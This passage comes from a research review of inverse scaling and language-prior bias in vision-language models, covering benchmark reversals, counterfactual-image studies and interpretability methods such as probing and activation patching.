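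An example from Saxena and colleagues fits this explanation. The pictures show a light blue thermos, and the camera moved right. Qwen3-VL 32B noted that a blind on the left had become more visible and answered "left". The 2B model answered "right", but it reasoned that the thermos had shifted slightly to the right. A nearby object would normally shift left in the image when the camera moves right, so the small model probably reached the correct answer through a mistake of its own. One example can't show that the 32B model makes this error consistently, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

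Other studies also find that these models have difficulty with left and right. *When Left Is Right?* (2026) makes the same distinction between camera motion and motion on the screen, and finds that most existing models do poorly on left-or-right questions. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tested nine video models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on an object's direction of motion. A simple classifier could read the direction from the models' internal activity 75 to 98 per cent of the time. Yet when the models had to choose among four written answers, seven of the nine scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model can evidently hold information about direction internally without using it to answer correctly, although this experiment included no large models.

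*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports below-chance scores on camera motion and interprets them as a bias against the correct answer. Those scores are at most three points below chance, so they are much weaker evidence than the 32B model's score. The test also shows no reversal by size. Three sizes of the older Qwen2.5-VL scored 15.3, 16.0 and 18.0 per cent, from smallest to largest, where guessing gives 16.7.

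Forensic Detection is a more extreme case, in which the model must pick which of four images is most likely to be a real photograph. In the rerun, InternVL3.5 2B scored 23.5 per cent, slightly under the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 30B-A3B model scored 2.3 per cent, or 3 of 132 questions. Four dense models from 2B to 14B all beat it by nearly the same margin, which is what we would expect if they were all guessing or always choosing the same letter.

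Saxena and colleagues checked whether the order of the options caused the low score. A model that always answered "B", for example, would do badly if the real photograph were rarely the second option, but its score would rise sharply when the options were reordered. The 30B-A3B model scored no more than 8 per cent in any order, so always choosing the same letter can't explain its result.

Two likely explanations remain. The InternVL model may prefer the artificial images, as Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B did in one published example, where it rejected the real photograph because the texture of some pillars looked "almost too perfect" and chose an artificial image as the most realistic. Or the InternVL model may have given answers that the scoring couldn't use, such as a claim that all four images were artificial. When Saxena and colleagues sampled wrong answers for a later check, they had to filter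 out some that were empty or consisted of a single non-letter character. They don't report how many of these came from this subtask, and none of their printed examples shows an answer from InternVL 30B-A3B. A tally of its answers to the 132 questions would show which explanation is right.

In either case, the small models' higher scores didn't come from better visual perception. The Forensic Detection and Multi-view Reasoning results make up 6 of the 16 strongest cases, and they would mislead anyone who chose a small model because of them.

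### A real skill at jigsaws

On Jigsaw, by contrast, two small models can clearly do the task, and do it better than larger models from the same families. Each question shows a picture with a corner missing and two candidate pieces, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the rerun, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 80.7 per cent and the 32B model 60.7. Molmo 2 4B scored 80.0 and the 8B model 58.7.

The size of the gap still depends on the order of the options and even on the hardware. When Saxena and colleagues swapped the two options, the Qwen 32B model rose to 70.0 per cent and the 4B fell to 76.0, which reduced the 4B's net advantage from 30 to 9. Its lead over Qwen 30B-A3B stayed at 25, and Molmo 2 4B's lead grew from 32 to 40. A rerun of the original order on a different computing cluster, with the same models and questions, gave Qwen 4B a net advantage of 25 over 30B-A3B instead of the original 36. In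 other cases the advantage grew by a similar amount, so the rerun gives no reason to think that the strong cases were flukes of a single run.

The published gaps also let us work out how all six Qwen models did on Jigsaw in the main experiment:

| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 64.7 | 84.0 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 70.7 |

The smallest model, the 2B, is about as bad as the 32B, and the largest is about as good as the 8B. The 4B model stands out from the rest. If size itself damaged this skill, we would expect the 2B model to do well too. It is at least as plausible that an accident of training made the 4B model unusually good, though it would be a coincidence for the same thing to happen to Molmo 2 4B.

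### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Requiring an immediate answer may put larger models at a disadvantage if more of their ability lies in reasoning. Saxena and colleagues therefore reran both models in all 375 cases, telling them to think step by step before answering. The median net advantage fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model still led by at least five in 96 cases, the larger model now led by at least five in 101, and neither led by that much in the other 178.

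Some of the drop would probably have happened without reasoning. The 375 cases are the ones in which the smaller model did best with one particular prompt, and a small model that was partly lucky with that prompt will tend to do worse with any other. The study did not test new wording without also asking for reasoning, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to this luck. Some of its results suggest that luck played a part. The smaller model's accuracy fell in 251 of the 375 cases, and across all 375 it fell by an average of 3.9 points, while the larger model's rose by 5.2.

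The difference between benchmarks is more informative, because the selection was the same for all of them. Nearly half of the cases on MME and BLINK survived, against fewer than one in ten on MMMU. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more when the hard part is working something out than when it is getting the answer from the image. That seems right for many MMMU questions. One asks for the return on a share that rises from $35 to $45 and pays no dividend, which is 10/35, or 28.57 per cent. Gemma 3 12B had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to do the division, and it chose 27.39 per cent. The 4B model chose correctly.

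Reasoning can't correct a mistake about what is in the picture. One BLINK question asks which of two marked points has the darker surface. Point A is on a light wall and point B is on a dark sofa. Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B placed both points on the sofa, so it reasonably concluded that the colours were the same. The 32B model located both points correctly and gave the right answer.

### Wrong labels and leaked questions

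A larger model can also lose because the benchmark's answer is wrong. Three of the researchers checked 127 flips in the smaller model's favour, and a majority judged that 20 of them (15.7 per cent) had a bad or ambiguous label. The sample deliberately overrepresented questions that an AI judge had flagged, so the true share is probably lower. The doubtful labels were mostly on MME and on questions that test knowledge.

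There are too few bad labels to account for the strongest cases, but they could account for a small net advantage. When a label is wrong, the model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and this will more often be the larger model. In the Calculus case, 23 flips favour the smaller model and 15 favour the larger, so four bad labels among the 23 would reduce the net advantage from 8 to 4, below the threshold. The researchers didn't check the flips in the larger model's favour, which may also include bad labels.

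The other worry is contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on test questions. These benchmarks have been public for years, and Saxena and colleagues can't rule out that larger models were trained on more of the questions. This would mostly hide inverse scaling, because it would raise the larger models' scores. Contamination could create a reversal only if the smaller model had been trained on more of the questions or had memorized them better. That is possible for an isolated peak such as Qwen3-VL 4B's score on Jigsaw, but there is no direct evidence of it.

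### Reversals in the developers' own results

Some reversals already appear in published scores. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for all six sizes on dozens of benchmarks, both for versions that answer directly and for "thinking" versions that reason first. The table compares some of these scores with the BLINK scores that Saxena and colleagues measured for the direct versions.

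| Accuracy (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, direct (Qwen) | 53.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BLINK, direct (Saxena and colleagues) | 54.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| BLINK, thinking (Qwen) | 57.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| CountBench, direct (Qwen) | 88.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| CountBench, thinking (Qwen) | 84.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 |

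On CountBench, a test of counting objects, direct answers get steadily worse across the three sizes from 2B to 8B. Those results alone would be a clear example of inverse scaling, but the larger models do much better, with the 32B scoring 94.9 per cent, and the thinking versions improve from 2B to 8B. So neither the 8B model's visual ability nor its size can fully explain its low score.

In the two rows of direct BLINK scores, the 8B model beats the 32B by 1.8 points in Qwen's results but loses by 0.8 in Saxena and colleagues' results. A change of prompt and settings can evidently erase a reversal of a point or two on a whole benchmark. The 8B model beats 30B-A3B in both rows.

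The disagreement is larger for InternVL3.5. On BLINK, Wang and colleagues report 59.5 per cent for the 8B model and 57.6 for the 14B, so the larger model did slightly worse. Saxena and colleagues measured 47.4 and 49.5, which puts the larger model ahead. For 30B-A3B, Wang and colleagues report 60.4 and Saxena and colleagues 48.3. Nearly the whole family scored 4 to 13 points lower in Saxena and colleagues' independent test, and the 4B, 8B and 30B-A3B models fell the most. This makes it more likely that the prompts or the handling of the answers contributed to the 30B-A3B model's score of 2.3 per cent on Forensic Detection.

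A few reversals in the developers' results are too large to dismiss in this way. On VLMs Are Blind, a test of simple judgements about lines and shapes, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 87.0 per cent and the 235B model scored 80.4. The gap between the thinking versions is similar. On MuirBench, which asks questions about several images at once, InternVL3.5 38B scored 63.7 per cent and the 241B model scored 47.5, below even the 4B model's 53.1. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that the family's scores on multi-image benchmarks improve consistently with size.

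### Reversals without a prior answer

None of this tests whether larger models rely more on language. Saxena and colleagues did not change the images to make the correct answer unusual, and they did not record the models' answers without the image. They suggest several possible causes for the reversals, including a greater tendency to choose plausible wrong options and differences in training data, but say they can't distinguish between them using their data. In 271 of the 375 cases, the models being compared have vision encoders of the same size, so a difference in encoder size can't explain those reversals.

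The pattern of reversals doesn't fit the language-prior explanation particularly well. Reversals are most common on BLINK, and Fu and colleagues chose its tasks because a written description of the picture is of little help with them. Questions such as "Did the camera move left or right?" and "Which of these two pieces fits?" don't seem to have a usual answer. The explanation also fits poorly with the Autonomous Driving question that Saxena and colleagues print, where the 235B model took a red traffic light for yellow. Traffic lights show yellow least often, so a model that ignored the picture and guessed the usual colour would more likely have said red or green.

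Language priors could still cause some of the other reversals, especially when the picture contradicts the answer that background knowledge suggests, but standard benchmarks contain few questions like that.

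## Do larger models trust prior knowledge over the picture more than small ones do?

Larger models rely more on prior knowledge in some model families and follow the picture more closely in others. Five studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes on counterfactual images, which standard benchmarks mostly lack. One reports that larger models rely more on priors across six families, while another finds the opposite in three of four families. Differences in how the studies score answers explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

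### Correct answers, prior answers and other errors

A typical test uses two pictures that differ in one detail, such as an ordinary cat and the same cat with three tails. The model gets the same question about each, "How many tails does this cat have?" On the altered picture, "three" is correct, "one" is the answer expected from prior knowledge, and anything else is another kind of error.

Accuracy on the altered pictures doesn't distinguish between the last two kinds of answer, although only prior answers are relevant to the guess that larger models have a stronger language bias. If a larger model is less accurate than a smaller one because it says "four" more often, it is worse at counting tails, and the reason may be unrelated to its prior. A larger model can also be more accurate and still give more prior answers, if it makes fewer other errors.

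For this reason the share of prior answers is a better measure than accuracy, but it can mislead too. A model that guesses at random among four options gives the prior answer 25 per cent of the time. Imagine a larger model that recognises every cat and then says "three" half the time and "one" half the time. Its share of prior answers is twice the guesser's, yet it is also twice as accurate. It makes sense to look as well at

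image share = correct answers / (correct answers + prior answers)

which is 50 per cent for both of these models. It shows how often the picture prevails when the answer is one of the two that compete.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) points out that *VLind-Bench* and several other tests of this kind also assume that all models have the same priors. A small model that never learned how many rings the Audi logo has can't be biased towards four. If a larger model says "four" more often, it may simply have learned the fact. That would be a stronger prior in one sense, but it wouldn't mean that the larger model gives less weight to what it sees.

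### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made 464 pictures on seven topics and saved each at three resolutions. They added a leg to animals, changed the number of stripes or rings in brand logos, added or removed stars and stripes on flags, removed or replaced chess pieces, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. The other two topics are optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", because earlier tests had often included the answer suggested by prior knowledge in the question.

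Five leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered test pictures, they were right 17 per cent of the time and gave the answer that prior knowledge suggested 76 per cent of the time. They did worst on animals, where they were right 2 per cent of the time and gave the prior answer 94 per cent of the time. All five said that a puma with five legs had four.

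These mistakes were also very consistent. Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet every question five times. o4-mini gave its most common answer 91 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 95 per cent of the time. Claude was right on 16 per cent of single attempts, and right at least once in five attempts on 23 per cent of questions. GPT-6 Luna gained much more from repeated attempts on WorldBench, where its errors were less systematic.

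The results include two sizes for each of three open model families. The table gives averages over the seven topics, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct (%) | Prior answers (%) | Other errors (%) | Image share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 12.2 | 59.0 | 28.9 | 17.1 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 13.6 | 72.3 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.6 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
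| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.9 | 67.9 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| Molmo 7B | 38.4 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| Molmo 72B | 36.4 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 60.3 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading for two of the three families. Mistral's Pixtral gets slightly more accurate with size, but its prior answers rise by 13 points. Molmo gets slightly less accurate, and its prior answers fall by 9 points. Molmo gives far fewer prior answers than the other two at either size, possibly because its developers trained it to point at objects, which can help it count them.

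Vo and colleagues see "interesting traces" of inverse scaling in Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. The larger Pixtral model gave more prior answers, but mostly in place of other errors, and its image share hardly changed. The small drop in the table may come from the optical illusions, where half the pictures are unaltered and the familiar answer is correct. We can exclude the illusions if we assume that every wrong answer about them was a prior answer, as nearly all were for the five leading models. Pixtral's image share is then about 9 per cent at both sizes. Qwen2.5-VL's still falls, from about 16 per cent to 9, so the larger Qwen2.5-VL model does seem to follow the picture less.

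Some of these questions are hard enough that falling back on the prior is sensible. Counting 31 chess pieces on a board that normally holds 32 takes time, and people with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark. A model that can't count the pieces reliably will be closer to the truth if it answers "32" than if it guesses. The larger model may be better at recalling the usual answer, which would raise its share of prior answers on hard questions even if it treats clear pictures the same way a smaller model does.

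The paper also compares open and commercial models. The four open models, from the Pixtral and Qwen families, gave prior answers 63 per cent of the time on average, against 76 per cent for the five commercial ones, which the paper presents as support for the idea that more knowledge brings more bias. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in much more than size and the commercial developers don't publish parameter counts. Two later commercial models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, gave prior answers 57 and 54 per cent of the time, less often than Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

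### A trend across six families

In *Bigger Is Not Better*, Grob, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim in favour of the language-bias guess. They find that larger models rely more on language priors, across six model families and three benchmarks of counterfactual images. They presented the work in July 2026 at an interpretability workshop held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Reviewing for workshops is usually less strict than for the main conference.

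Six families are a lot for this kind of comparison. If size had no effect and each family were equally likely to move either way, all six would move towards the prior only one time in 64. But an overall trend can include families that go against it, and the abstract of *Bigger Is Not Better* gives no figure for how large the trend is. It matters whether prior answers rose by two points or twenty, and whether they replaced correct answers or, as in Pixtral, other errors.

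### Rabbits with four ears

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the difficulty of counting from the test by using mostly small numbers. Their 554 pairs of pictures include examples such as a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. An image generator drew the ordinary version, then changed one count while keeping the rest of the scene. The researchers checked every pair by hand and had the faulty ones redrawn.

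People answered 98.9 per cent of questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent on the altered ones. The 16 models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the prior answer to 39.1 per cent of questions and another wrong answer to 11.4 per cent, so 77 per cent of their errors were prior answers. Each question had one correct option, one prior option and two others, so random errors would have been prior answers only a third of the time.

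Four of the open families in the study have three sizes each, and the largest model in each family has 27 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, accuracy on the altered pictures rises with size and the share of prior answers falls. The image share must therefore rise too, so these results don't have the ambiguity of Pixtral's. In Gemma 3, accuracy falls with size and the share of prior answers rises.

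If size made no difference and each family's three models ranked in random order, prior answers would fall steadily with size in at least three of the four families less than 2 per cent of the time. *CounterCount* is therefore good evidence against a general rule that larger models have a stronger bias. Gemma 3 is an exception, though, and poor counting conditions can't explain it, because people find the test trivial.

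The two commercial models in the study don't help settle the effect of size. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones, well below Gemma 4 31B at 64.6 per cent. Alzahrani and colleagues presume that the commercial models are larger. If they are, the comparison supports the language-bias guess, but a difference in training could produce the same gap.

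### Which of two colours scores higher

Larger models do well on colour, which is easier to see than the number of legs. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 recoloured pictures from Visual-Counterfact, the dataset that *Pixels Versus Priors* introduced, and compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three older families. For a blue banana, they recorded whether the model gave "blue" or "yellow" the higher score as its next word, allowing for different spellings, rather than grading a written answer.

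This method compares only two words, which excludes other errors, so its result is closer to the image share than to accuracy. "Blue" and its equivalents scored higher in 58 per cent of cases for InternVL2 8B and 87 per cent for the 26B version. For Qwen2-VL, the figure rose from 75 per cent at 7B to 96 per cent at 72B. For LLaVA-1.5, it was 91 per cent at both 7B and 13B.

LLaVA-1.5 looks slightly worse with size on a second count in the same paper, which sorts the 493 pictures by whether the model's answer matched the picture or the prior. The answer matched the prior for 33 pictures (7 per cent) with the smaller model and 56 (11 per cent) with the larger. In the other two families, the share of answers that matched the picture still rises steeply with size, from 57 to 83 per cent in InternVL2 and from 72 to 92 per cent in Qwen2-VL.

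The researchers also tried pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects and asked which was bigger. As model size increased, InternVL2 fell from 76 to 74 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 rose from 75 to 81. Little can be concluded from these results, because agreement fell to about half when the researchers asked "Which is smaller?" instead. The models may have been responding to the word "bigger" more than to the objects.

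### When the arrow contradicts the names

Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, used diagrams instead of photographs. UML is a standard notation for drawing how the parts of a program relate. In a class diagram, each box names a class, or type of thing, and the line between two boxes shows their relationship. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" means a dog is a kind of animal, which UML calls inheritance. Two other relations, aggregation and composition, link a whole to its parts. The fourth, dependency, means one class needs another.

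For each diagram that fits common sense, the benchmark has a second diagram with the same names and the arrow reversed. Both come with the same question, so if the correct answer is true for one, it is false for the other. The prompt explains the notation and tells the model to rely on the picture alone. Models may answer "Unknown", but this counts as wrong. A harder version has a chain of three classes with both arrows reversed.

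The table gives accuracy for the two open families, averaged over the four relations and three image sizes. The last column is the 32B model for Qwen3-VL and the 38B model for InternVL3.5.

| Accuracy (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, arrow fits the names | 40 | 78 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL, arrow reversed | 22 | 32 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL, three classes reversed | 35 | 10 | 44 | 32 |
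| InternVL3.5, arrow fits the names | 69 | 37 | 68 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5, arrow reversed | 39 | 2 | 15 | 19 |
| InternVL3.5, three classes reversed | 47 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

On the simple reversed diagrams, Qwen3-VL improves steadily with size, but the smallest InternVL3.5 model scores far higher than all the larger ones. On the three-class version, five of the six larger open models score below the 2B model in their own family.

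The study scores answers only as right or wrong, so a model with a low score could have answered from prior knowledge, answered "Unknown" or misread the diagram. Cheng and colleagues therefore checked whether the models had the skills the task requires. They replaced the class names with initials, so that "Dog" became "D" and the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. A model passed if it listed the labels correctly in at least 95 per cent of these diagrams and answered at least half of the arrow questions correctly.

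Of the four Qwen3-VL models, all but the 2B passed both checks. Of the InternVL3.5 models, only the 38B did. The 4B and 8B versions could read the labels but answered only 12 and 49 per cent of the arrow questions correctly, and the 2B failed both checks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the apparent inverse scaling in InternVL3.5 comes from missing skills.

They are clearly right about the 4B model. It scored below 1 per cent on dependency whether the arrow fitted the names, contradicted them or linked two initials. A model that followed its prior would have done well when the arrow fitted the names. The 4B model must have answered "Unknown" nearly every time or read the arrows backwards, much as Qwen3-VL 32B seemed to do with camera movements.

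The 2B model's results are harder to dismiss. It listed the full class names correctly in at least 95 per cent of the reversed diagrams, so it failed to read labels only when they were initials. It also used the arrows in the composition diagrams, judging by its scores of 91 per cent on those that fitted common sense and 72 per cent on their reversed twins. A model that ignores the arrow gives both twins the same answer and gets at most one right, so its two scores can't add up to more than 100. The 2B model's scores add up to 163, so it got both twins right in at least 63 per cent of pairs.

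InternVL3.5 38B scored 96 and 52 per cent on the same diagrams. It got about 95 per cent right when the diagrams used initials, so it could read these arrows very well. On aggregation it did even better with initials, but got only 23 per cent of the reversed diagrams right, against 45 per cent for the 2B. The 38B therefore followed the arrow less often than the 2B on the two relations it reads best. This looks like real prior bias in the larger model, unless it answered "Unknown" much more often when the names were familiar.

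Even so, the trend isn't steady. Accuracy on reversed composition diagrams rises from 5 per cent at 4B to 35 per cent at 8B and 52 per cent at 38B, and aggregation follows the same pattern. The 2B model is an outlier in its family, much as Qwen3-VL 4B was at jigsaws. A single high score at the small end is weak evidence of U-shaped scaling, though the overall results resemble it.

The cleanest comparison in the study is between Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, because both were right at least 97 per cent of the time with initials. These are their scores on the reversed two-class diagrams at the smallest image size:

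| Accuracy (%) | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 63 | 84 |
| Composition | 84 | 97 |
| Dependency | 83 | 91 |
| Inheritance | 77 | 50 |

The larger model is better on three relations but 27 points worse on the fourth, inheritance. That gap isn't chance, because inheritance has 2,300 diagrams. Larger images don't remove it, since the 32B model stays between 49 and 53 per cent at all three image sizes. A larger model can evidently follow the picture more than a smaller one on one kind of question and less on another, which an average over the four relations doesn't show.

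The three-class results are weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen3-VL 2B beats the 32B by three points, but it got less than 1 per cent right with initials and only 40 per cent when the names revealed the answer, so its score probably doesn't reflect skill. It is more interesting that the 32B scored 32 per cent while the 8B scored 44. Prior bias may explain that gap, but the larger model might also just be worse at following a chain of arrows, and the test with initials doesn't rule this out because it used two-class diagrams.

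OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than its Mini version, which is presumably smaller, on both kinds of reversed diagram. The full model scored 91 per cent on the simple ones and 86 on the chains, while Mini scored 88 and 65. Reversing the arrow in a two-class diagram did not lower GPT-5.4's score on average.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Families | What it counts | Do larger models follow the picture more? |
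|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | counting, illusions, grids | Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo; 7B to 124B | correct, prior and other answers | Molmo yes, Qwen2.5-VL no, Pixtral about the same |
| Grob and colleagues | three sets of counterfactual images | six families | reliance on priors | no |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | counting, mostly small numbers | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Gemma 4; up to 32B | correct, prior and other answers | yes, except Gemma 3 |
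| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | colours | InternVL2, Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5; 7B to 72B | the higher-scoring of two words | InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL yes, LLaVA-1.5 about the same |
| Cheng and colleagues | arrows in diagrams | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5; 2B to 38B | right and wrong answers | Qwen3-VL mostly, InternVL3.5 unclear |

Differences in scoring explain Pixtral's result and make InternVL3.5's hard to interpret. They can't explain the results for Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3, whose larger models were less accurate than the smaller ones and gave more answers that matched prior knowledge.

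The format and wording of the question seem to matter little. Alzahrani and colleagues also ran their whole test without answer options, and the share of answers based on prior knowledge was almost the same, at 39.3 per cent. The results also hardly changed when they replaced a specific name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal".

The strength of the prior affects how many prior answers a benchmark produces much more than model size does. In *CounterCount*, models gave the prior answer for 73 per cent of altered bugs but only 9 per cent of altered houses. They also gave it about twice as often when something was missing as when something had been added. Vo and colleagues chose subjects with very strong priors and usually changed the count by just one, so their test is much harsher. On animals, every Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL model got less than 1 per cent right, which left almost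 no room for a larger model to do worse.

But a harsher test lowers the scores of small and large models alike. Strong priors would reverse the effect of size only if they hurt large models more than small ones. The UML results don't support this, though it is plausible because a larger model has probably seen more about pumas and their four legs. In those results, reversing the arrow hurt the open models most on inheritance and aggregation, by about 51 points each. From Qwen3-VL 8B to 32B, accuracy fell on one of these relations and rose on the other.

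Another possible explanation is that the bias grows only in very large models, though three models don't fit this. Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL go up to 124 and 72 billion parameters, whereas the largest open model in *CounterCount* has 32 billion. But Qwen2-VL 72B is a counterexample for colours and Molmo 72B is one for counting, and Gemma 3 shows the bias at 27 billion.

The effect of size also varies between generations of models from the same developer. Alibaba's larger models follow the picture more in Qwen2-VL, less in Qwen2.5-VL, and more again in Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. The tests differ between these results, so part of the variation may come from questions about colours being easier than questions about legs. Different tests can't explain the variation in Google's models, because Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 answered the same questions about the same pictures and size had opposite effects on them.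 Something other than size must have changed between the two generations, such as the training data, the vision encoder or the way Google joined the parts together, but the study wasn't designed to find out which.

Qwen2.5-VL's result is also unexplained. The colour test, the UML test and the test with small numbers didn't include this model, so its result could come from the model itself or from the unusually hard questions. Running both of its sizes on the *CounterCount* pictures would be an easy way to tell.

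## When a model gives the expected answer, did it fail to see or fail to use what it saw?

For a simple feature such as colour, models mostly fail to use information that has reached them. When a model calls a blue banana yellow, researchers can usually still detect the blue inside the language model. The answer is less clear for harder details, such as the number of legs on an animal. A fifth leg often leaves a trace in the language model, but the model may never turn it into a count of five.

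There are two basic accounts of these errors. On the perceptual account, the vision encoder or the connector loses the detail, so the language model can rely only on its prior. On the arbitration account, the detail reaches the language model, but the answer still follows the prior. Arbitration is the process that determines whether the answer follows the image or the prior.

Whether a model failed to see a detail or failed to use it matters for inverse scaling because arbitration between the image and prior knowledge happens in the language model, which is the part that grows. If a vision encoder that stays the same size tends to lose a detail, it will probably lose it in every version of the model, so that loss can't easily explain why a larger version does worse.

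### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A language model is a stack of layers, often 28 to 80 of them. Each layer updates one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, using information from earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model computes its next word from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to find one fact in the hidden states. To look for blue, they could collect hidden states *h* from pictures of known colours and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

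*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for blue objects and negative for others. They then try the probe on new pictures. A common measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random blue picture higher than a random picture of another colour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The logit lens roughly estimates what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer, and it needs no training. A model converts its final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every word it could produce next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, so researchers can see whether "blue" or "yellow" scores higher at each layer.

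Probes and the logit lens show what information researchers can read from a model's hidden states, but that information may not affect the answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers ask the model the same question about an image of a blue banana and an image of a yellow one, copy some hidden states from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

### The blue banana, layer by layer

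Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used all three methods on ten models, seven with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and three larger versions. They started with the logit lens. When "blue" overtakes "yellow", it does so on average 36 per cent of the way through the layers in DeepSeek-Janus and 71 per cent in Qwen2-VL 7B. An early crossover doesn't guarantee that a model will end up favouring the picture. LLaVA-OneVision favours the picture in 96 per cent of cases and InternVL2 8B in 58 per cent, although their crossovers come at similar points, 60 and 66 per cent of the way through.

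They then tested the perceptual account directly. If a model answers "yellow" because it has lost the information that the banana is blue, its hidden states for the blue and yellow bananas should be more alike than when it answers correctly. They measured the distance between the two sets of hidden states shortly before the crossover and found almost no such pattern. The average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for wrong ones. In six of the ten models the difference was not statistically significant, and in three of the other four the distance was larger when the model got the colour wrong.

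Linear probes gave the same result in the seven smaller models. Their AUC was between 0.865 and 1 a tenth of the way through the layers, and at least 0.987 halfway through. The early probes' confidence was also about the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. For InternVL2, average confidence in the colour shown was 0.958 before correct answers and 0.961 before wrong ones.

This is good evidence that perceptual loss doesn't cause most of the colour errors. It comes from an easy case, though, because a new colour over a whole object is one of the simplest things for an encoder to preserve.

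The paper's most striking comparison is weaker evidence. Across the seven smaller models, success correlates at 0.847 with the final gap between the two colours' scores, but at only 0.198 with the strength of the encoding. But success here means that "blue" has the higher final score, so a correlation with the size of the final gap is close to automatic. The encoding strengths are also hard to compare between models. They range from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus, and much of that range may come from the general scale of each model's vectors. And with only seven models, the true correlation could still be substantial even though the measured one is 0.198.

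### What patching and steering add

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of the models, using 100 pictures for each. They replaced the hidden states of all tokens at one layer of the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. This flipped 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. They take this as proof that the chosen layer causes the decision.

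However, if every hidden state at a layer is replaced, later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the yellow banana instead of the blue one, so the next word should be the same as for the ordinary photograph. The flip rate is then roughly the share of pictures for which the model named the right colour in both versions, and it would be much the same at any layer.

Replacing only some of the tokens is more informative. Replacing the image tokens alone flipped 51 to 84 per cent of answers, while replacing the text tokens alone flipped at most 2 per cent. The layers after that depth evidently still get the colour almost entirely from the image tokens. Qwen2-VL 7B is a partial exception, because replacing its image tokens produced only 70 per cent of the full effect.

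Replacing only the last token flipped 0 to 1 per cent of answers. The choice of layer explains this better than the account given by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who conclude that the method, which is standard for text-only models, fails for vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched only the last token in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, layer by layer, using 197 pairs of pictures such as a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich. The patch did little through the middle layers, but its effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36 and stayed high after that.

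The experiment by Zhou and colleagues also shows how little the extra leg matters to the model. By the last layer, the patch carries the whole effect of the edited picture on the answer. It raises the score of the true count, relative to the familiar one, by an average of 0.301, which multiplies the odds by only

*e*^0.301 ≈ 1.35

The model therefore responds to the third leg, but nowhere near enough to change most of its answers.

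Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' patching is also limited because it turns correct answers into prior answers, whereas supporting the arbitration account requires evidence that a model that answered "yellow" had usable information that the answer was "blue". Their steering experiment comes closer to providing that evidence. They averaged the hidden states for altered pictures, subtracted the average for ordinary ones, and added a multiple of the difference at every token while the model answered new questions. They also tried using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, to strengthen features tied to the altered pictures and weaken those tied to the ordinary ones.

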